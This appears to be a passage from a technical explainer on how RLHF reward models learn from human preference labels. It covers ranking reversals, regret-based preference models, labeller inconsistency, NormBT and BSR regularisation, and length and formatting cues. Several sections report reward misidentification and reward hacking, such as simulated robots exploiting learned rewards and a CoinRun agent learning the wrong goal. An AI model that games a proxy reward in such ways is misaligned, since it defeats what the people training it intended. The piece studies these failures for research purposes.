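The reversal doesn't depend on ε being tiny. At ε = 0.4, labellers pick A over B and A over C 60 times in 100, and B over C 88 times. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that labellers will pick A over B only 47 times in 100. Unlimited labels would not change this, because the calculation already uses the exact choice rates. The result does depend on which pairs labellers compare. If nobody compared B with C, A would get the highest score.

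The example shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. With these true values and small log odds, the ranking reverses only if the pair B and C gets more than four times the average attention given to the other two pairs. The proof also assumes a fixed set of items, each with its own score, whereas a reply in a chatbot's training data usually appears in only one comparison. The same conflict could arise between kinds of reply, such as hints and solutions, but Xing leaves that case for later work. Votes on the Arena site contain some inconsistency that no set of scores can reproduce, though uneven attention is only one possible cause.

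### What response times add

The time people take to choose might show how large a difference was, even if their choices can't. Xing tested this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true difference for every pair, in steps from 0 to 3.

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about this difference in distance, a small amount but several hundred times as much as the choice did. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

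The same difference also affected some participants in the experiment much more than others. For each step in the true difference, the log odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Eye tracking gave some evidence of defaults. At a given true difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of true difference. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, but people may also look longer at the bar they are about to pick.

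Judging angles is a perceptual task with a right answer, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for judging chatbots' replies. The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for the tutor, where a labeller misses an important difference. Large differences between the bars were easy to see, so people judged them quickly. A labeller who doesn't think about the pupil's next step might also answer quickly, because one reply looks more thorough. That quick answer could then be mistaken for an obvious preference for the wrong reply. Graded labels have a similar limit, since people can't grade a difference they haven't noticed. Annotation platforms usually record how long each decision takes, so developers could test response times on real preference data with little extra work.

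### What people judge when they compare behaviour over time

Even when labellers notice everything relevant, a reward model can learn the wrong objective from their choices if its training relies on a wrong assumption about what they are judging. This problem arises when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot or excerpts from a conversation. The usual method assumes that people tend to prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards.

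Suppose a teacher compares two excerpts from tutoring sessions. In one, the tutor dictates the steps and the pupil writes down the correct answer, five sixths. In the other, the pupil hasn't reached an answer but has just realised that two fifths can't be right because it is less than a half. If only correct answers earn a reward, the first excerpt has the higher total reward. The teacher may well prefer the second because of what the pupil can do next.

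Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge such clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1, so its best possible total is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination. It collects −2 and can still get −3 from there, so its regret is −5 − (−5) = 0. In another clip it drives two steps away. It again collects −2, but the best it can get from there is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−9) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. If people instead choose by regret, with the same logistic formula,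 they pick the first clip 98 times in 100.

When luck is involved, regret measures the quality of the decisions, not their outcomes. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket therefore has both a high summed reward and some regret.

Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10, while a safe option pays nothing. People who compare outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If people made random errors, and fewer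 of them when the difference between outcomes was large, their error rates could supply the missing information.

Random errors in people's choices don't help identify the objective in another case, where a task ends as soon as the system reaches its goal. Suppose a delivery van's reward for every step rises from −1 to +1. The sums for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the van now gets more total reward by driving around forever than by making its delivery.

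The team tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a van around a grid. Each move cost money, hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars, and reaching the destination earned 50 dollars. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed data from people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had taught everyone the true reward, they could calculate which model predicted the choices better.

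Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-out choices, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is modest, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Knox and colleagues then used the preferences to learn the reward. With small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret assumption produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward assumption. With about 180 or more, both always did. The team had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward method, which did worse than random driving without those data.

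The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available behaviour, which in many tasks requires expertise. To judge an excerpt of tutoring by regret, for example, a labeller needs to know what a good tutor could still achieve with this pupil. The method also has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers during training. This was manageable on a small grid but is a research problem for language models.

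### Why the wrong assumption often does little harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems trained on the usual assumption work so well even if people judge by regret. When labellers choose by regret, training recovers each action's optimal advantage rather than its reward. The optimal advantage is the action's regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action in any situation and negative for every other action.

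Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It can also speed up learning, because the best action has the highest immediate reward and the system doesn't have to discover the distant consequences. It would be simpler to pick the action with the highest advantage and skip reinforcement learning.

Problems arise because a trained network only approximates the advantage. Adding a constant to every value doesn't affect comparisons of equal-length clips, so the best action may have a learned value above or below zero. If a system can return to where it started and collect a positive total along the way, it has an incentive to repeat the loop forever. If every such loop has a negative total, it has an incentive to finish, even when the task requires it to continue. The two ways of using the learned values performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this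 explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, where all rewards are zero, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a complete task. It optimises the policy for the score of the current reply, not the total over the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that a system should use an advantage in the same way, so developers may be doing the right thing for a reason other than the one they give. If the score is an advantage, the score for a leading question already includes the question's effect on the rest of the lesson, as far as the labeller foresaw it. Adding such scores over a whole conversation would be riskier. Each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, so the totals could favour longer or shorter conversations for reasons unrelated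 to anyone's preference.

### Getting labellers to follow the assumed model

Developers can try to get people to follow the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this, again with a delivery van on a grid. They wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying reward.

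In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the researchers displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. Both displays clearly brought people's choices closer to what the corresponding preference model predicts, and the rewards learned from those choices improved. This shows only that people can be influenced. It isn't a practical way to train a reward model, because a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it.

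Training people to calculate one of the quantities is more practical. With 10 people per group, it also moved choices towards the intended model. But choices that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward function. When people had trained in summed reward, the usual method learned rewards that led to worse driving, which the researchers attribute to what summed reward can't reveal. They then trained people on the van task and had them judge a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over to the game, but training in regret didn't measurably change people's choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people's choices in that game were also already close to the regret model, which left less room to improve.

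The simplest method was to change the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift that could have been chance. In a version with random teleporting tunnels, asking people which path they would rather start with was meant to make them consider where the van ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret, which wasn't the intended model.

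These are small studies of an artificial task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models they compared mostly coincide when people judge single replies. Still, the wording of a question can change which preferences people express even when their goals stay the same. A tutoring company may get different labels if it asks "Which reply is better?" than if it asks which reply will help the pupil solve the next sum alone.

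### Agreement, noise and consistent oversights

Labellers disagree often enough that the cause matters. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT's labellers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three people chose among four labels for each comparison. All three agreed on 39.18% of the samples and all three differed on 8.29%, whereas random guessing would give 6.25% and 37.5%. This means that a pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. The figures from these projects aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the number of possible labels differ.

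People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of 683 such pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, people rated differently worded versions of the same request more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. Inconsistency may be less common in preference pairs, because people often find it easier to be consistent when comparing responses than when rating them.

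Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers don't reflect any preference. On other questions, people may form a preference only when someone asks, based on whatever is on their mind at the time. If a person picks A over B 75% of the time in such situations, a reward model can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But if the answer changes with the wording of the request or the order of the replies, the reward model may learn those features instead. The researchers accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, rest on stable preferences.

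Collecting more labels reduces the effect of independent random errors, but not of errors that most labellers share. If each labeller has a 70% chance of picking the better reply, a majority of 11 labellers picks it 92% of the time. Now suppose labellers compare two replies to a pupil, a worked solution and a leading question, and the leading question is better because the worked solution leaves the pupil nothing to do. If 60% of labellers don't notice this and choose the worked solution because it looks thorough, a majority of 11 picks it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on all the labels would score the worked solution higher, and more labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

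Some evidence suggests that real errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers haven't shown that removing these annotators produces a better reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work push labels in a consistent direction, and proposes ways to check for this.

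Labellers who agree may all be overlooking the same thing. In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. The models may have judged more carefully, or they may have shared the same habits. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't show which, because a labeller who always overlooks the pupil's next step will give the same answer each time. A developer could check for a shared oversight by having experienced teachers judge a small sample of the pairs slowly and comparing their choices with the original labels.

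## Why rare or small differences get a weak training signal

A reward model can fail to learn the teacher's preference for hints even when labellers notice everything that matters and label correctly. Few pairs may depend on that preference, so it can change the average loss only slightly. Or the network may represent the two replies in those pairs as almost the same, which limits how strongly each pair can change the network.

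### A rare criterion in an average

The cross-entropy loss is an average over all pairs. Suppose 5% of pairs depend on whether a reply leaves the pupil something to do, and labellers follow this criterion in 90% of those pairs. A network that hasn't learned the criterion predicts 0.5 for these pairs, and its loss on them is 0.693. A network that has learned it predicts 0.9, and its average loss on them is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or 0.325. The difference of 0.368 applies to only 5% of pairs, so the loss on the whole dataset falls by 0.018 nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms). Accuracy on the affected pairs rises from 50% to 90%, which raises overall accuracy by two percentage points. The real gain is usually smaller, because other features already predict some of these choices.

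So a developer who keeps the training run with the lowest loss may keep one that never learned the criterion. Such a run has a lower loss than one that did learn it if it typically gives the recorded choice a probability of 70.5% instead of 69% on the other 95% of pairs.

Chance differences between training runs can also hide the gain from learning a rare criterion. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained three ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the same 99,926 pairs with different random seeds. The models' accuracy on 22,561 held-out pairs ranged from 74.3% to 74.9%. A criterion that decides 1% of pairs can add at most about 0.4 points, less than the difference between the best and worst seeds. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 1.4 points.

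A developer can easily tell whether the network has learned the criterion by testing it only on the pairs that the criterion decides. About 50 of the 1,000 held-out pairs would depend on the hint. A network that guesses gets about 25 of those right, while one that has learned the criterion gets about 45. But to run this test, the developer first has to know that the criterion exists and find the pairs it decides.

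If the network can recognise the rare pairs and has enough data, predicting 0.9 on them still minimises the loss, however rare they are. As the network fits the common pairs, their gradients increasingly cancel out, while those from the rare pairs keep pointing in one direction. But training usually ends after one pass through the data, which limits how many updates include rare pairs. Lin and colleagues' runs had 3,123 updates of 32 pairs each. A criterion that decides 5% of pairs appears in most updates, but one that decides 0.1% appears only about 100 times in the whole run, or once every 31 updates.

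### When rare pairs look like common ones

Rarity is a bigger problem when the network can't distinguish the rare pairs from common ones. Teachers generally prefer a hint to a full solution, but not when three hints have already failed. Suppose the network's internal vectors don't reflect how many hints have failed, so it scores the hint above the solution by the same margin in both situations. In 95% of the pairs the pupil has just started, and teachers pick the hint 69% of the time. In the other 5% the pupil is stuck, and they pick it 10% of the time. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the overall share, 0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 66%. The reward model therefore scores another hint above the full solution even when the pupil is stuck.

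Xing's least-squares approximation for near-even choices also weights each comparison by its share of the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a related result for preferences of any strength: if a Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies the developer samples for comparison.

Giving the rare pairs more weight helps the stuck pupil only if it leads the network to learn a feature that separates the two situations. Without that feature, counting each rare pair ten times lowers the predicted share for the hint to 49% in both situations, so the reward model scores the two responses almost equally for both kinds of pupil.

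### Prediction error times representation distance

Small differences get a weak training signal even when the relevant pairs are common. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number. They are identical except that one tests whether j is prime and the other tests whether n is. Only the first works, so the label is clear, but a language model may represent both programs by nearly the same vector.

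The effect of this similarity follows from the formula for the score. Let h be the internal vector for a reply and w the list of weights in the scalar head. The score is r = w·h + b, where b is a constant. In a preference pair the constant cancels:

d = r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1. Multiplying it by the slope of d with respect to w gives the gradient at the head, and taking the length of that vector gives its size:

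gradient = (σ(d) − 1) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

size of gradient = |σ(d) − 1| × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The size of the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the representation distance. The prediction error is the probability the network gave to the option the person didn't choose, and the representation distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors for the two options. If two pairs both have a prediction error of 0.5 and their distances are 10 and 1, their gradients have sizes 5 and 0.5. The first pair changes the head ten times as much as the second, even though the network is equally wrong about both.

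The effect on each pair's own score difference is even more uneven. A training step changes w in proportion to the gradient, which already scales with the distance, and the score difference then changes by the change in w times the distance again. With a step size of 0.01, the first pair's score difference grows by 0.5 and the second's by 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already published the formula for the head's gradient. The formula is exact for the head, but the head contains only a tiny fraction of a reward model's weights. Xie and colleagues derived an upper bound for the rest of the network by assuming that if two replies have similar vectors, a small change in the network's weights moves both vectors in similar ways. The gradient is then at most a constant times the prediction error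 times the distance between the vectors, and it may be much smaller.

The assumption may not hold for every pair. Two programs may have nearly the same vector now, but training the layers below could change their vectors in different ways, and the network could then quickly learn to separate them. Xie and colleagues therefore measured how closely the distance between representations correlates with the sensitivity of the score difference to all the network's weights. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's gemma-2b-it. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start but rose to 0.93 after some training.

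Gradients also grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. The team measured this on RewardBench, a public reward-model benchmark with labelled pairs in four categories. The Reasoning category, which includes the prime-factor programs, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

### Rescaling each pair

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

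weight = running mean of distances / distance of this pair

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the running mean is 5.5, the pairs with distances 10 and 1 get weights of 0.55 and 5.5, and both gradients at the head become 2.75. The weighting changes how the gradient is split between the pairs but not its average size. The method treats the weight as a constant when it calculates gradients, because otherwise the network could lower the loss just by moving the two vectors apart.

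The running mean is necessary because distances change greatly during training. After each batch, the new mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's average. Dividing by the raw distance alone gave 65.0% accuracy on Reasoning, about ten points lower than with the ordinary loss.

The main experiments used the two small language models above (two and three billion parameters) and two collections of 80,000 pairs. Unified-Feedback combines feedback from many open datasets, while Skywork is a smaller, curated collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and then for NormBT.

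| Model and training data | Reasoning | Chat-Hard | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

NormBT improved Reasoning scores in all four settings. When the researchers compared the Gemma models' predictions on individual pairs, its advantage was largest where the distance was small, which is consistent with their explanation. Scores on Chat-Hard, a set of deliberately tricky conversational pairs, hardly changed. Under the ordinary loss, training on Skywork instead of Unified-Feedback raised Chat-Hard scores by 33 points for Gemma and 28 for Llama, so these scores had been limited mostly by the data.

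The team also tested one NormBT model on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style. On its Hard pairs, where the style favours the wrong reply, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%. A model that had learned nothing about these pairs would get about half of them right. Accuracy this far below half means the model had learned something that favoured the wrong replies, which a weak training signal can't explain.

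### How solid the gain is

Most of these figures come from single training runs, but Xie and colleagues repeated one comparison with five random seeds per method and 40,000 pairs. NormBT raised the Reasoning score by 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The ordinary loss reached only 65.3% on Reasoning with this smaller dataset, so doubling the data added about ten points, roughly twice the gain from NormBT.

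Gradient clipping, a routine technique that caps unusually large updates, raised the Reasoning score from 75.4% to 78.0% in the first setting. This is nearly half of NormBT's gain, even though clipping doesn't compare distances. Multiplying each pair's loss by the rated difference in quality raised the score to 78.1%, but did worse than the ordinary loss on Chat-Hard. NormBT scored higher than either method, so the distance correction seems to provide some additional benefit.

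Reasoning scores also vary widely between training recipes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the same 2B base model, trained on data from the same collection, scored between 53.9% and 72.4% on Reasoning, depending on the variant. Label smoothing, which replaces the hard label with a slightly less certain one, gave the best result. It beat the ordinary loss by 13 points in that paper but was 3 points worse in Xie and colleagues' experiment. A gain of five points could easily depend on the other settings.

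One such setting is the optimiser. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, in which a gradient ten times as large produces a step ten times as large. The popular Adam optimisers rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. This evens out changes in the gradients' overall scale, but a pair with a large gradient still outweighs pairs with smaller ones in the same batch, so the imbalance shouldn't disappear.

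### What else a small distance can mean

NormBT gives more weight to similar replies regardless of why they are similar. They may differ in a small but decisive way, as the prime-factor programs do, or they may be equally good, in which case the label is nearly random. In the example above, an incorrect label on the pair with distance 1 would push the head with a force of 2.75 under NormBT, instead of 0.5.

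Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was limited in their data because most pairs came from people or careful curation, and they had removed pairs with identical ratings. That filter does not remove pairs where a labeller saw no real difference but gave slightly different ratings anyway. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, training on pairs of middling replies often failed, which suggests that labels on close pairs can be too noisy to learn from. For a developer with one hurried label per pair, NormBT will therefore probably help less than it did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and it may do harm.

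Rescaling also leaves the relative sizes of the weight changes from each pair the same. Suppose the vectors for a leading question and a worked solution differ by 10 in the direction that reflects length, and by 1 in the direction that reflects how much work is left for the pupil. The gradient at the head then changes the weight for length ten times as much as the weight for the pupil's work, and NormBT multiplies both changes by the same number. If the overall distance between the vectors is large, NormBT also gives the pair less weight than average, even though the difference that matters to the teacher is small. The method helps with pairs that are similar in every respect, such as two programs that differ by one letter, but not with pairs that have both a subtle difference and an obvious one.

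The researchers also tested whether NormBT helps in choosing replies. For each of 1,000 prompts, the reward models picked the best of up to 402 replies, and NormBT's picks scored higher than those of the other methods. But the scores came from another reward model, which had seven billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, the collection that also supplied the tested models' data. If replies that leave work for the pupil are rarely preferred in that collection, the scoring model probably won't rate them higher either. The test therefore shows that NormBT's picks agree better with a larger model trained on data from the same source. The researchers didn't train a policy on the scores.

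### Keeping scores centred on zero

Hong and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same formula. They found that the overall size of the head's weights hardly changes during training, so to increase score differences, the network must move the two vectors apart or line up their difference more closely with the head. On two 3B models, the average distance between the vectors grew throughout training, and some pairs ended up much farther apart than most. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes reward models overconfident and less reliable on unfamiliar replies.

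Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages batches whose scores are high or low overall. The penalty doesn't limit the difference between the two scores in a pair, since scores of 50 and −50 add nothing to the batch's sum. It therefore restrains extreme scores only indirectly, although Hong and colleagues describe that as its purpose and the vectors of their BSR models did vary less in length. Unlike NormBT, the penalty doesn't give similar replies a larger share of the training signal.

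The team tested BSR on an 8B model with the Skywork data. At the strongest setting, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. On the Easy pairs, where style favours the right reply, it fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, and accuracy on mathematics fell by two points. These results look more like the model relying less on style than like it getting better at recognising small differences in content. Relying less on style can still help on the Hard pairs, where it is part of the problem.

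The baseline in that comparison was a reward model that Skywork's developers had released, so differences in training could have contributed to the result. Their effect was probably small, because Hong and colleagues' own model with a very weak penalty scored almost the same as the baseline, at 47.9% on Hard.

Other tests of this kind of penalty are less encouraging. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, BSR scored 74.4% on Reasoning, one percentage point below the ordinary loss. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of the standard recipe.

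Lin and colleagues independently tested both remedies by training a small text-classification network, DeBERTa-v3-base, with NormBT and with BSR, using three seeds for each. The ordinary loss, NormBT and BSR all averaged 74.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. This shows that neither remedy brings a general improvement that a developer would notice in the usual accuracy figure. The result is still compatible with the gains on Reasoning, because the held-out pairs were mostly ordinary ones. If NormBT improved accuracy by five points on a twentieth of the pairs, the overall figure would rise by only 0.25 points, less than the variation between seeds.

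There is little evidence from larger models. Xie and colleagues tested no model above three billion parameters, and a larger network might already place a correct program and a faulty one farther apart, which would leave NormBT less to correct. Hong and colleagues found that BSR's advantage grew with model size, but only between 1B and 3B models. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a measure of semantic alignment to the Bradley-Terry loss instead of rescaling pairs by distance. This raised Chat-Hard scores by more than four points on both a 2B and a 9B model.

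## How surface cues take the place of the intended criterion

Two replies to a pupil usually differ in more than what the teacher cares about. One is usually also longer, friendlier or set out in neat steps. A surface cue is an easily detected feature like these that correlates with being chosen but isn't what the person choosing meant to reward. The label records which reply was chosen but not why, so a reward model can predict most choices from the cue and learn little about the criterion.

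### Several rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs from the tutor, and the teacher always chose a guiding question because it leaves the pupil something to do. In 80 pairs, the rejected reply was just "It's five sixths", so the chosen reply was longer. In the remaining 20, the rejected reply was a full worked solution, so the chosen reply was shorter. The table shows how many pairs each of three scoring rules gets right.

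| Rejected reply | Pairs | Prefer the reply that leaves work for the pupil | Prefer the reply with more words | Prefer the reply with a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Worked solution | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Counting words gives 80% accuracy, which is higher than most reward models reach on real data, but it fails on exactly the pairs where length and the teacher's criterion favor different responses. The question-mark rule makes no mistakes here, but it would also reward a question that gives the answer away. Adding more pairs of these two kinds can't distinguish it from the teacher's rule. Statisticians call this underdetermination, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well and only a pair they rank differently can rule one out.

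Labelling errors make the correct rule harder to tell apart from counting words. If labellers follow the teacher's criterion only 75% of the time, the correct rule predicts 75% of the labels and counting words predicts 65%, so the gap in accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10.

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, which doesn't show what rule produced it. Some newer reward models write a critique before they choose, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with the reasons people gave. Among the choices that matched the human label, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B open reward model. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the reward model's critique called both replies factually correct and favored the better-structured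 one. The human annotator had chosen the same reply because the other contained historical errors. A model can easily make the right choice for the wrong reason when there are only two options. On mathematics problems, the same test rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether the critiques matched the human reasons.

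Surface features can also raise accuracy without bringing a reward model closer to what people meant. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four inputs besides the text: the reply's length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's public preference data, the chance that a randomly drawn preferred reply scored above a randomly drawn rejected one rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The labellers may well have cared about toxicity but may not have cared about length, and the accuracy figure includes gains from both.

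### Why training finds the easy rule first

Gradient descent learns word counting first from the 100 pairs above, even though the teacher's rule fits them better. Suppose again that the vectors for the two replies differ by 10 in the direction that reflects length and by 1 in the direction that reflects work left for the pupil. Before training, every prediction is 0.5. Each pair then pushes the weight for length by 0.5 × 10 = 5, upwards in 80 pairs and downwards in 20, so the average push is 3 upwards. Every pair pushes the weight for the pupil's work upwards by 0.5.

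With a step size of 0.01, the weights after one step are 0.03 and 0.005. The score difference is 0.3 + 0.005 = 0.305 in the 80 pairs and −0.3 + 0.005 = −0.295 in the other 20. The network now ranks those 20 pairs wrongly, even though every label was correct and one of its two features predicts all the labels.

If training continues on all 100 pairs, length reaches nearly its full influence after about 15 steps. The pupil's work takes about 380 steps to outweigh length in the 20 pairs, and from then on the network ranks every pair correctly. Training usually makes a single pass over the data, so it may end long before then. A real network also changes its features as it learns, which could shorten or lengthen the delay.

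### Causal confusion in robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot control tasks with a known true reward. They used this reward to label 52,326 pairs of runs, trained a reward model on the pairs, and trained a robot on the reward model. They then compared that robot with one trained on the true reward.

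| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models also scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The reward model had learned to give more reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed and reward were slightly correlated in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

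Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of the cause itself. Removing irrelevant sensor readings helped greatly in the reaching task but didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading measure came from a relevant reading. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it.

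The scratching task is the closest to a subtle objective. Whether a scratch counts depends on contact, movement and force together, and the reward model had all this information. More data, a larger network and error-free labels didn't get the robot to scratch. When Tien and colleagues added one ready-made input that recorded a successful scratch, performance improved drastically. They suspect that the network learns cues that involve a few variables and hold throughout a run, and so never learns the combination of contact, movement and force.

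Noisy labels made the robots perform much worse, but with two of the four kinds of noise, the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies this problem in reward models that learn from a fixed dataset. It relates the problem to a known failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Most later work on surface cues concerns language models, where nobody has a true reward to check against.

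### Length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *One Bias After Another* by using school mathematics questions, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how long the explanation is. They had a language model solve each question many times, then kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or padded.

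None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested judged correctness independently of length. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, but usually picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models, which are among the best on public benchmarks, were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think such selection can overcorrect.

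The usual measure of length bias, the correlation between score and length, can hide such a reversal. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalised padding in the test, yet its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on a broad benchmark. Long replies may be better on average in that benchmark. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 for its own method on RM-Bench, the lowest of the methods it compared. This figure is hard to interpret because the right correlation for replies of mixed quality isn't necessarily zero.

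### Formatting and confident style

Formatting cues are easy to detect, since a few lines of code can count them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, the asterisks that mark bold type, and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". It also measures the share of a reply's words that appear in the question.

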